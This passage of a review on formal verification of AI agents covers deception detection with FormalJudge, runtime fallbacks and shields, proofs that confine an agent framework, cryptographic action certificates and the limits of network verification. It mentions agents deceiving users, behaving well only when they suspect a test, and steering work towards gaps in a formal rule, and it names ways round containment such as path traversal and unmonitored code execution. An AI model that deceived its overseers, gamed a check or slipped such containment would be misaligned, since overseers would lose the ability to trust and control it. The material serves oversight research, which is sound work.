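FormalJudge also enabled a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to detect deception by agents ten times its size with over 90 per cent accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues say that the method provides mathematical guarantees instead of probabilistic scores. The guarantee covers only the last step, where the verdict follows if the answers and the rule are right. If the agent had admitted the failure in its final sentence and the language model had overlooked it, the solver would still have proved the agent deceptive. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most remaining errors arise when the language model breaks up the question or extracts the facts.

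Such errors can accumulate over the 15 questions in the deception check. If the model answered each question correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, all 15 answers would be correct in only about 74 per cent of runs (0.98¹⁵). Not every wrong answer changes the verdict, but the solver cannot detect which answers are wrong. The method is also open to persuasion, although the paper claims it is immune. The solver does not use the agent's explanations, but the language model has to read the agent's final answer to judge whether it disclosed a problem.

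The proof itself may contribute little to the gains. Zhou and colleagues argue that Python checks cover only particular cases, whereas Dafny can prove a property for all inputs. But every fact in the example above has a fixed value from one run, so a single line of Python could apply the same rule. The advantage probably comes from asking narrow questions and combining the answers in a fixed way. Researchers could test this by giving the extracted facts to an ordinary program and comparing its verdicts with the solver's.

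The accuracy figures also depend on the reference labels, which came from language models. According to the main text, three models judged every run three times, and the majority vote became the label. One of the three was Claude 4.5 Opus, which FormalJudge also uses, so it helped set the labels that FormalJudge was scored against. If the judging models make the same mistake, a method can score well by making it too. For VitaBench, however, the appendix describes labels from Claude 4.5 Opus alone.

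The Deceivers labels are more independent, because the researchers deliberately broke the tools in half of the runs. But they counted an agent as deceptive if it then gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem, which is nearly the same as FormalJudge's rule. This may help explain why the gain was largest on Deceivers. The results are good evidence that FormalJudge applies a stated definition more consistently than a language model does alone, but weaker evidence that people would agree with its verdicts.

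### If visible reasoning reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how oversight works and how it could degrade. Written reasoning would be less useful to overseers if models solved more problems without it or learned to control what it shows.

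Evidence from actions is more robust in this respect. An agent has to call a tool to delete a file, even if it never writes down why, and the surrounding software can record the call without relying on the model. A rule about approvals therefore works equally well whether or not the agent explains itself.

But monitors that check only actions miss some of what an overseer needs to know. Kekatos and colleagues attribute their low detection rate on R-Judge to harm in what the agent wrote, such as misinformation or unsafe advice. The records that ContrAgent missed were also harmful in their meaning, not in their procedure. A list of tool calls also doesn't show why an agent acted as it did. An agent might follow every rule only because it suspects a test. That suspicion affects how far an overseer can rely on the agent's good behaviour, but it wouldn't appear in the list.

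## Can a proof cover an agent that cannot itself be verified?

Software around an agent can block some harmful actions even if the agent behaves well only when it suspects a test. To prove that the software blocks them, engineers leave the agent's inner workings out of the proof. They assume the agent may choose any action at any time, and show that the software lets only permitted effects through. The idea comes from cyber-physical systems, where engineers often have to keep a machine safe without being able to verify its main controller.

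### A fallback for an unverified controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a monitor and a backup controller can override a primary controller that nobody has verified. One case it presents is a May 2016 flight over Arizona, in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The primary controller in this case was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

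The Simplex architecture, an established form of this design, combines an advanced controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a switch between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an unrecoverable state, even though it has not crashed yet.

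Before each step, the switch predicts where the advanced controller's command would lead. If the next state is recoverable, the switch allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof.

For the hovering drone, engineers no longer have to prove that the network aims within 1 metre of the target from every position up to 2 metres away, because the switch checks the current output. If the drone is 2 metres away and the network aims for a point 1.01 metres from the target, the switch rejects that output and halves the distance instead, which gives 1 metre. As long as the wind stays within its limit, the drone stays within 2 metres of the target, however bad the network is.

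Engineers do not always have to verify the fallback in advance, either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during the run can replace that step. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback proposes a path to a safe state and a monitor checks it. If a later proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last path that passed.

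When Auto GCAS overrides the pilot, it signals when the recovery starts and ends, and records data about it. The signal needs little explanation, because the F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, which pilots know from training, and only one reason for using it. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, so the designers timed recoveries to start only after an alert pilot would have acted.

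### Monitors that also check the model

The guarantee holds only while the real machine moves as the model predicts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, which derives runtime monitors from a verified model and proves that the machine is safe while it passes them. One monitor checks the controller's decision, and another checks whether the resulting motion fits the model. For the drone, the controller must aim within 1 metre of the target, and the drone must end up within 1 metre of where the controller aimed.

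| Position (metres) | Controller aims for | Next position | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | No alarm |
| 2 | 1.2 | set by the fallback and the wind | The decision failed its check, and the fallback took over |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | The motion failed its check, because the wind moved the drone by 1.6 metres |

The two alarms require different repairs. A failed decision suggests a fault in the network. A failed motion check means that the wind is stronger than the model allows, and the network may be working correctly. In that case the proof no longer applies, even though the drone is still 0.9 metres from the wall.

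Platzer gives the example of a model in which a ball loses no speed when it bounces. The safety proof for this model is correct, but a real ball fails the monitors because it loses speed. A motion check can reveal such an error only after the machine has departed from the model, which may be too late for the fallback to work. Sensor errors also complicate the check, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines that cannot measure their state exactly.

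### Shields for agents that learn

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that protects an agent while it is still learning by trial and error. The shield is built from a safety rule and a coarse model of the agent's surroundings. In one example, an agent learns to fill a hot water tank cheaply, and the level must stay below 100 litres. The valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, to limit wear, must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres if no water flows out, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

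The method finds such limits by treating the task as a game against the environment and removing every action that could let the environment force a violation later. The game for the tank has 602 states. Its size depends on the rule and the coarse model, so a more complicated learning agent does not make it larger. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) extends shields to rules that limit the probability of a failure.

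A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which leaves no override for an overseer to see, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. It gives no reason in either case, so an overseer who wonders why the valve stayed shut at level 94 has to work out the sum above.

Replacing actions can also hide what the agent has learned. If the agent receives the reward for the safe replacement, training does not teach it to stop choosing the unsafe action. The tank may then run safely while the agent keeps choosing actions that would overfill it, and only a record of the replacements would reveal this.

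Some designs do explain refusals. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a robot that can try out an instruction internally without carrying it out. It could then tell an inspector that it will not go somewhere because that location is too close to a drum of nuclear waste. They had not yet built it. *ShieldAgent* (2025) presents a system that returns a written justification and the rules an action breaks. However, the system is itself an agent, so the overseer has to trust its reading of the situation.

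### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the approach to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for language-model agents. A framework is the software that receives the model's choices and carries them out. They prove that the agent reads files only in its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps.

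The proof is in Dafny, which FormalJudge also uses. It represents the agent as a function with no code, only a declared result type. The type allows four kinds of action, and Dafny has to show that the policy holds for every action of that type, in any order. The proof does not depend on whether the agent is careful, incompetent or malicious.

The framework appears as two state machines. The abstract machine contains only the steps that the policy allows, and the concrete machine models what PocketFlow's main loop does. Three conditions connect them:

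1. The machines start in matching states.
2. Whenever the concrete machine can take a step, the abstract machine can take one with the same action from the matching state. The two steps produce matching events and end in matching states.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete step.

Dafny also proves that the abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. The theorem is that the concrete machine then obeys it too. This holds because the first two conditions give every concrete run a matching abstract run, built one step at a time. Every step of that abstract run obeys the policy, so by the third condition the concrete run does too.

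Suppose the agent asks for a file outside its workspace. PocketFlow should reject the request. The rejection counts as an event with no effect, which the abstract machine can match. If a programmer had forgotten the check, the concrete machine would read the file. The abstract machine has no matching step, so the second condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

The trusted base includes the policy, the definitions of "matching", Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the model's output into a typed action, but not the agent. Dafny compiles the verified code to Python. Moon and Varshney tested the resulting program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. The proof does not cover timing, simultaneous actions or hardware faults.

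### Proof effort and empty specifications

Language models wrote the specification, both machines and the proof. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times, on one agent that reads files and another that retrieves documents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Dafny needed at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the agent's program. This is little computation for a formal proof, but the interface has only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney leave frameworks with dozens of kinds to future work.

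A language model that writes both the specification and the proof may produce a specification that any program would satisfy. To prevent this, the process normally derives the safety property without access to the program's code, so the property cannot simply describe what the code already does. The result must then pass three tests:

1. Dafny must accept it as well-formed code.
2. The proof must fail when the process removes most of the invariant and empties the supporting arguments.
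3. The proof must fail when a language model plants a plausible error in it.

Every path passed all three, including some from a run with access to the code. In that run, the rule about tools held only because the list of tool calls was always empty.

### Which harms can the policy name?

The method works for effects that software can recognise at the interface, such as sending data to an unknown address, moving money or deleting a file. Like the monitors that check only actions, it does not check whether an agent's statements are true. If an agent falsely tells a customer that it has made a refund, the framework detects only a permitted message.

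Even when a formula can name an effect, the proof guarantees only the condition written in the formula. The published theorem requires every file path to start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is "/work", the path "/work/../secrets" meets this requirement, but on most computers it leads outside the workspace. Unless other code simplifies paths first, reading this file would count as safe under the theorem.

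The policy also limits which tools the agent calls but not what it asks them to do. Moon and Varshney point out that the guarantee becomes nearly worthless if the permitted actions include a general command line, which can do almost anything, so they recommend narrow interfaces.

Stricter policies can include human approval, as in *Agenra* (2026), which checks live tool calls with a core verified in Lean. The core uses up an approval before the tool runs, so the agent cannot reuse that approval. The core confirms that the approval exists, but not that the reviewer made a good decision.

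### Effects that bypass the interface

The guarantee also assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified interface. If the agent can run its own Python code with network access, the theorem places no limit on what that code sends. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox to restrict what the whole program can reach. Sandboxes can fail too, and Moon and Varshney cite a flaw that remained in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain full control.

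*Proof of Execution* (2026) supports giving the credentials for outside services only to the component that carries out approved actions. An agent that finds another route to a payment service still cannot log in. This makes the assumption easier to check, because an engineer can look for copies of the credentials instead of every possible route. The precaution does not help with effects that need no credentials, such as filling up a shared disk.

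Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent can learn from the certificate which effects the framework would block even if the agent tried to cause them, but not whether the agent would try. The proof is the same whether the agent never requests a forbidden file or does so repeatedly. PocketFlow's verified record might not distinguish these cases either, because it lists only permitted reads and tool calls. To find out what the agent attempted, the overseer needs a separate log of rejected requests, and even that log would not show the agent's reasons.

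### A certificate for each action

The PocketFlow proof covers all actions in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) instead requires each call to come with its own proof that it preserves an agreed contract, so nobody has to design a permission rule and prove it safe for every call it allows. As with proof-carrying code, the receiver only has to check the proof.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a cryptographic version for consequential actions, such as approving an invoice or deploying code. It starts by translating the rule into arithmetic, where 0 means true and any positive number means false. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. Suppose a refund must be exactly $42 and must go to account 7 or account 9. The rule becomes

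(amount − 42)² + (account − 7)² × (account − 9)²

| Proposed refund | Value | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| $42 to account 9 | 0 + 4 × 0 = 0 | yes |
| $50 to account 9 | 64 + 4 × 0 = 64 | no |
| $42 to account 8 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | no |

The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the value is 0, and the receiver rejects the refund if the proof fails. The certificate also identifies the policy, the action and the settings of the proof system.

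Part of the data can stay secret. For example, the receiver could confirm that the account is on the approved list without seeing the rest of it. But the proof shows only that *some* secret data satisfies the rule, so the public part of the certificate must tie the agent to the official list, perhaps through a cryptographic fingerprint. Otherwise the agent could invent a list that contains the account it wants to pay.

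A valid certificate would prove that this action satisfies this formal rule, apart from a small chance of error and provided the cryptography is sound. Gabbay stresses that it would not prove that the rule is good or that the program translating the rule into arithmetic is free of bugs.

The general method is still mostly mathematical. Gabbay gives the translation and proves it correct, but in mid-2026 he was still working on a practical implementation and had not measured how long the proofs take to produce. More specific systems are further along. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses an existing prototype to show that an agent can prove a request satisfies a policy while keeping some of the data private. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) goes further, with a working gateway and measured results, whereas the evaluation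 of an earlier system, Aegis, only simulated proof times. The gateway still relies on the private values behind each proof having been correct when the agent committed to them.

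## How does the size of a system limit verification?

The PocketFlow proof is small because it covers only the software around the agent. A proof about the agent itself, or about a whole machine, may have to cover far more states than a computer can check one by one.

The warehouse robot's model has three yes-or-no variables, so it has eight states. Each additional variable doubles the number of states, so n variables give 2ⁿ. Ten variables give 1,024 states, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers call this growth "state explosion."

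Size limits the verification of even ordinary systems. A robot on a 20-by-20 grid has 400 possible positions, so five robots have 400⁵, or about 10¹³, joint positions. Checking them all at a million per second would take about four months, and adding a sixth robot would increase that to about 130 years. A language model that accepts 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length.

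A proof is sometimes possible even when a system has a huge number of states. The hovering drone has infinitely many positions, but three short checks cover them all. The difficulty is finding a structure that lets one step of reasoning cover many states.

### Searching many states at once

Symbolic model checking describes a set of states with a formula instead of listing them. For 100 switches, "an even number are on" describes 2⁹⁹ states. A binary decision diagram, a compressed flowchart that tests one variable at a time, represents this set with about 200 tests, because at each switch it only has to distinguish whether the number of switches on so far is even or odd.

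The search computes the set of states that the system can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. If a set contains a bad state, the tool works backwards through the earlier sets and picks one state from each. The counterexample is therefore an ordinary run and no harder to read than before. If the search finds no bad state, the set of all reachable states is an invariant, but a reader cannot see from a diagram with a million tests why the system is safe. Diagrams can also become very large, as with multiplication, where they grow exponentially with the length of the numbers.

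Bounded search uses a solver to check whether any run of at most k steps breaks the rule. For the robot's first, faulty design, the solver finds no violation when k is 2 and finds the three-step counterexample when k is 3. Raising k one step at a time ensures that the first counterexample found is a shortest one.

A result of "no violation" holds only up to the chosen search depth. If a model takes ten steps per second, a search to depth 50 covers five seconds of operation and would miss a fault that appears when a counter overflows after 65,536 steps. If a deep enough search finds no violation, that is a full proof, because the shortest path to a violation never visits a state twice. Seven steps are enough for a model with eight states, but the model of the five robots could require 10¹³.

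### A counterexample that cannot happen

Suppose the repaired robot's model also records the battery level, with 100 values, and which of 1,000 parcels the robot is carrying. The eight combinations of gate, robot and lock become 800,000 states. Abstraction shrinks the model by merging states that differ only in details the engineer chooses to ignore.

Suppose the engineer keeps only whether the gate is closed and whether the robot is on the crossing, which leaves four states. To avoid losing any real run, the abstract model allows an action if at least one of the merged states allows it. The gate can therefore close at any time, because the lock might be free, and the robot can enter at any time, because it might hold the lock. The model checker soon finds a violation.

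| Abstract run | Gate | Robot | Can the full model do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | open | off the crossing | yes, with the lock free |
| gate closes | closed | off the crossing | yes, because the lock is free |
| robot enters | closed | on the crossing | no, because the robot does not hold the lock |

The counterexample is false. In it, the gate closes because the lock is free, and the robot then enters as if it held the lock. The abstract model permits this because it uses a single state for both cases, the lock being free and the robot holding it.

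Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, removes such errors automatically. It tries to replay each counterexample on the full model to check whether the violation is real. If the replay fails, the tool adds a detail that separates the wrongly merged states, in this case the lock, and searches again. The new abstract model has eight states. The system can reach four of them, and none of those four breaks the rule. Because the abstract model contains every real run, this result holds for all 800,000 states.

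An overseer who saw the false counterexample would look for a fault that does not exist. The final abstract model, however, is a useful explanation because it shows that the gate, the robot and the lock are enough to guarantee safety, whatever the battery level or the parcel. CEGAR does not always reach such a model. Each yes-or-no detail it adds can double the size of the abstract model, and if the system has infinitely many states, CEGAR may never finish.

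### Checking the parts separately

Engineers can also check each component under an assumption about the others. In the repaired design, the robot never drives onto a closed crossing, provided that the gate stays open while the robot holds the lock. A separate check of the gate confirms this assumption.

In the faulty design, the gate guarantees only that it will not close while the robot is on the crossing, but the robot needs to assume more than that. Unlike the four-state counterexample, the failed check shows this mismatch directly.

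If the check for each of the five robots only has to assume that the others stay out of the area that robot has reserved, five separate checks cover 5 × 400 = 2,000 positions instead of about 10¹³ joint positions. But somebody has to find the right assumptions, and a check may fail only because an assumption is too weak.

Circular assumptions need particular care. If each of two robots is required to move once the other has moved, both can meet the requirement by standing still forever.

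### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Each on-off combination of a network's ReLU neurons is easy to check, but the number of combinations makes verification difficult. If n neurons could be either on or off for the inputs in question, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Kwiatkowska notes that the computation needed to find exactly which inputs lead to a given output also grows exponentially.

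Verifiers that use bounds avoid most of these cases through a form of abstraction. Their bounds may include outputs the network can never produce, which correspond to false counterexamples. Splitting the input range tightens the bounds, much as CEGAR refines an abstract model.

No known method is fast for every network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. One famous puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes

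ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 0 if this condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network can add up one such neuron per condition and use further neurons to detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Some input makes both totals zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which few computer scientists think is possible.

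This result concerns the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools got all 100 networks right.

### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was the standard test for years. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with a new solver called Reluplex. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

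In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the cases. Although 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, most neurons do not switch within a small range of inputs.

The competition now includes much larger networks.

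| Networks | Parameters | Question | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a learned certificate | 275 | Is the controller stable? | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable? | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Can tiny changes to an image change its label? | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
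| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. Some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the team that proposed the transformer test had removed the cases a simple method could already prove.

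Another tool, ACT, answered "satisfied" for all 200 transformer questions and received full marks. Those answers may be right, but the competition does not yet require proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests. The proposers also warn that the transformer test is bad at exposing unsound tools, because they removed most cases with a known counterexample.

The range of problems is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants wanted in the main contest. In 2026 there were 24, including VGG16, which was in the secondary contest in 2025. Writing a verifier is also getting easier. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work on Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, over two months.

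### Certificates for a handful of variables

A learned certificate must hold for every state in a region, while a question about an image concerns only small changes to that image. The certificates in the 2026 competition cover systems with two to six state variables. One benchmark included 12 questions about such certificates, and three tools settled them all, with six certificates passing and six failing.

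Other researchers may have verified certificates with more variables, but the number of boxes to check grows steeply with each one. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve. Verifiers need fewer boxes when they split only where necessary, though each extra variable still adds another direction to split.

The drone in the table has six state variables and moves in a vertical plane. To keep the problem manageable, the team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. The proof therefore applies to the network, and the difference between the network and the real drone is part of the trusted base.

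### How far proofs reach into language models

The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is slightly smaller than VGG16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's predicted next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. For changes of at most 0.002, the method certified the prediction on 40 per cent of 50 inputs. Replacing a word would usually change these numbers far more.

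Even this is not quite a proof, because the method relies on an estimate of its error, multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers chose a factor of 2 because it removed the wrong certificates they had found in their tests. This is good evidence that the factor is large enough, but it does not rule out other wrong certificates.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies individual layers of GPT-2 and parts of models with about a billion parameters. A common way to interpret a language model is to substitute a simpler network for part of a layer, one whose units have readable labels such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff prove a limit on how far this substitute can differ from the original over a range of paraphrases. Special training reduced the limit by about 90 per cent for one GPT-2 layer.

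However, the labels remained unstable. Only two or three of the 20 most active labels provably stayed in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the input. Some of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases when a synonym replaced a single word.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, because the bounds become too loose from layer to layer. They propose checking one block at a time. Each block's outputs would have to stay within the range of inputs that the next block's proof covers. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the range they covered was still about five times too small.

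Another approach is to verify only a small part of a language system. In one competition benchmark, a large model turns sentences into numbers, and the tools verify a 4,000-parameter classifier that takes those numbers as input. The classifier broke its rule in 662 of 1,080 cases. A proof for the other 418 would still depend on the large model, which nobody verified.

### Bounds on what a model will write

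Some researchers instead compute how likely a model is to break a rule. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the largest about 500 times the size of VGG16. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token and does not analyse the network's internal calculations.

For a given prompt, BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. An automatic checker tests each finished response. Suppose 70 per cent of responses begin with token A, 20 per cent with B and 10 per cent with something else.

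| Branches explored | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unresolved | Probability of an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | between 0.50 and 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | between 0.62 and 0.79 |

The lower bound counts only responses that the checker has accepted, and the upper bound also counts every unresolved response as acceptable. Both bounds are therefore correct whenever the search stops. If the model must respond acceptably at least 90 per cent of the time, exploring branch A is enough to show that it does not meet this requirement.

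With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible responses of 32 tokens. BEAVER still works because a few responses often carry much of the probability. Wadhwa and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. After about 511 runs of the model per prompt, BEAVER proved that the model failed the 90 per cent standard on 279 prompts and met it on one, leaving 20 undecided. Drawing responses at random took more than four times as many runs and proved failure on only 34 prompts.

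The same method can test whether a model's written reasoning predicts its answer. In a programming task, two models sometimes drafted secure code in their reasoning. BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10 per cent chance of being insecure for 22 per cent of one model's secure drafts and 49 per cent of the other's. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

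The bounds are only as reliable as the checker, which for toxicity was another neural network. They also cover one prompt at a time and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows very rapidly as responses get longer. An agent's run can contain thousands of tokens, and it also depends on what the agent's tools return, which the model's probabilities do not describe.

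For longer exchanges, researchers usually have to rely on samples. Moon and Varshney describe C³LLM, which estimates the risk in conversations with several turns as a range that contains the true risk with a stated level of confidence. The range applies only to the kind of conversation the researchers sampled.

### What a machine can check and what a person can read

When BEAVER proves that a prompt is risky, its evidence is a set of bad responses whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, similar to the drone's three crash paths. An overseer can learn a good deal by reading the most likely responses. But the whole search tree can take up nearly 5 megabytes, about as much as ten novels in plain text.

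A program can process far more evidence than a person can read. At one minute per case, a person would need more than five working weeks to read an average collision-avoidance proof from Marabou.

A claim can also be easy to read but hard to check. "No tiny change to this image changes its label" is one short sentence, but the competition's winner could not prove or disprove 77 of the 200 such claims about small transformers.

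Faster processors and symbolic methods let machines check larger systems, but they do not shorten the evidence. Abstraction and checking components separately can help with both problems. If all the robots on the grid run the same program and follow the same rule to stay out of each other's reserved areas, a proof about one robot applies to them all, and the proof for fifty robots is no longer than the proof for five.

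## What happens when the specification is wrong or incomplete?

A verification tool compares a model with a specification, so its verdict can be correct and still mislead the overseer. If fifty robots follow the same faulty rule, one short proof certifies the fault in all of them. A rule may hold only because the situation it governs never arises. The formula may mean something different from the instruction it was based on, or the model may leave out events that happen in the real environment. Some goals, such as preventing "harm", may be impossible to state formally.

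### Rules that hold emptily

The rule "every request eventually gets a grant" is true in any model where nobody can make a request, even if the system has no way to grant one. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true.

A typing error can make a rule hold for a useless reason. In the repaired design for the warehouse robot, the robot can take the lock only while the gate is open and the lock is free. Suppose an engineer types "held" instead of "free". The lock is free at the start, so the robot can never take it and never enters the crossing. The rule that the gate must be open whenever the robot is on the crossing now holds only because the robot is never there. The rule also has a valid certificate, with the invariant "the robot is off the crossing and the lock is free". An engineer would probably spot the mistake by reading this invariant, but would not spot it from the verdict "satisfied"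 alone.

A vacuity check catches such cases by making the rule harder to satisfy. The rule about requests is

G(request → F grant)

The check replaces "F grant" with "false". The new rule is true only if no request ever occurs, so if the tool proves it, the original rule holds vacuously. Otherwise the tool returns a counterexample, a run that contains a request. Here the counterexample is good news, because it shows the engineer a situation that the rule governs. A full check replaces each part of the formula in turn with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to satisfy.

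Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001) that typically 20 per cent of formulas held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new chip design. They found that a vacuous result always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings.

Formulas that describe a situation can be trivially true too. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) translated 24 dangerous motorway scenarios from an international standard into signal temporal logic, so that a monitor could find them in driving logs. In early attempts, most of the formulas were trivially true for certain recordings, such as those that began with two cars already dangerously close. This happened partly because "p until q" holds at once if q is already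 true, even if p is false. Reimann and colleagues fixed this by requiring a period without danger at the start.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) applies a similar check to a gate that approves or refuses an AI agent's actions. A solver proves that the gate refuses actions when it cannot work properly, as long as its settings are right. A second check confirms that the model of the gate also allows the wrong settings, under which the gate would let actions through. If the model excluded those settings, the proof could not show whether the settings matter.

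Passing a vacuity check shows that each part of a rule matters, but not that the rules together cover the whole design. A coverage check tests whether they do by changing part of the model and repeating the proof. If the rules still hold, they may not cover that part.

| Change to the robot's repaired design | Does the safety rule still hold? | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The gate may close while the robot holds the lock | no | The rule covers this part of the design |
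| The robot can never leave the crossing | yes | A rule is missing, because the robot could block the trucks forever |
| The robot may take the lock again while it holds it | yes | Nothing is missing, because the change has no effect |

A program can make thousands of such changes, but a person has to decide which of the harmless-looking ones point to a missing rule.

### A hotel that starts two days late

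An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how a translation can change an instruction. A user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. FormalJudge, their system for checking agents with a solver, turns the instruction about the hotel into

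flight → check-in ≥ arrival

The solver correctly rejects the booking, because 15 March is before 16 March. But "on the day of arrival" has become "on or after the day of arrival".

| Check-in | Does it follow the instruction? | Does it satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | no | no |
| 16 March | yes | yes |
| 18 March | no | yes |

If check-in were on 18 March, the traveller would have nowhere to sleep for two nights, but the solver would still prove that the booking obeys the date rule. The original example cannot reveal this error because the formula and the instruction give the same result for 15 March.

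Such an error matters more when an agent revises its work until it passes. Zhou and colleagues found that feedback from formal specifications raised agents' accuracy from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent over three rounds, while feedback from ordinary language-model judges brought no improvement or made results worse. But the same feedback would steer an agent towards any gap in the formula. If the hotel were cheaper from 18 March, an agent with a tight budget could move the booking and pass every check.

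### What a counterexample exposes and a certificate hides

People tend to notice when a rule is too strict, because it rejects correct actions. Suppose the flight lands at 1 a.m. on 17 March, so the traveller books a room from 16 March to have a bed on arrival. The formula rejects this booking, and when the traveller sees the reported violation, they can tell immediately that the rule is wrong. The original instruction was wrong too, and nobody had noticed until the tool produced this example.

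A rule that is too weak gives no such warning. Suppose a booking program offers only check-in dates on or after the day of arrival. A verifier could certify that every trip the program books satisfies the formula. Each step of the proof would be correct, and the verifier would return no counterexample for anyone to inspect.

To expose a weak rule, somebody has to ask for runs that satisfy it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI systems could generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. For the hotel, the candidates could be "check-in ≥ arrival" and "check-in = arrival". A solver would quickly find a trip that arrives on 16 March and checks in on 17 March, which only the first allows. The traveller can reject this trip without knowing any logic. People would also not have to judge whole rules, which they tend to approve too readily.

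The method cannot expose a mistake that both candidates share. Neither formula for the hotel mentions the time of day, so comparing them would never produce the example of the flight that lands at 1 a.m.

### When a language model writes the specification

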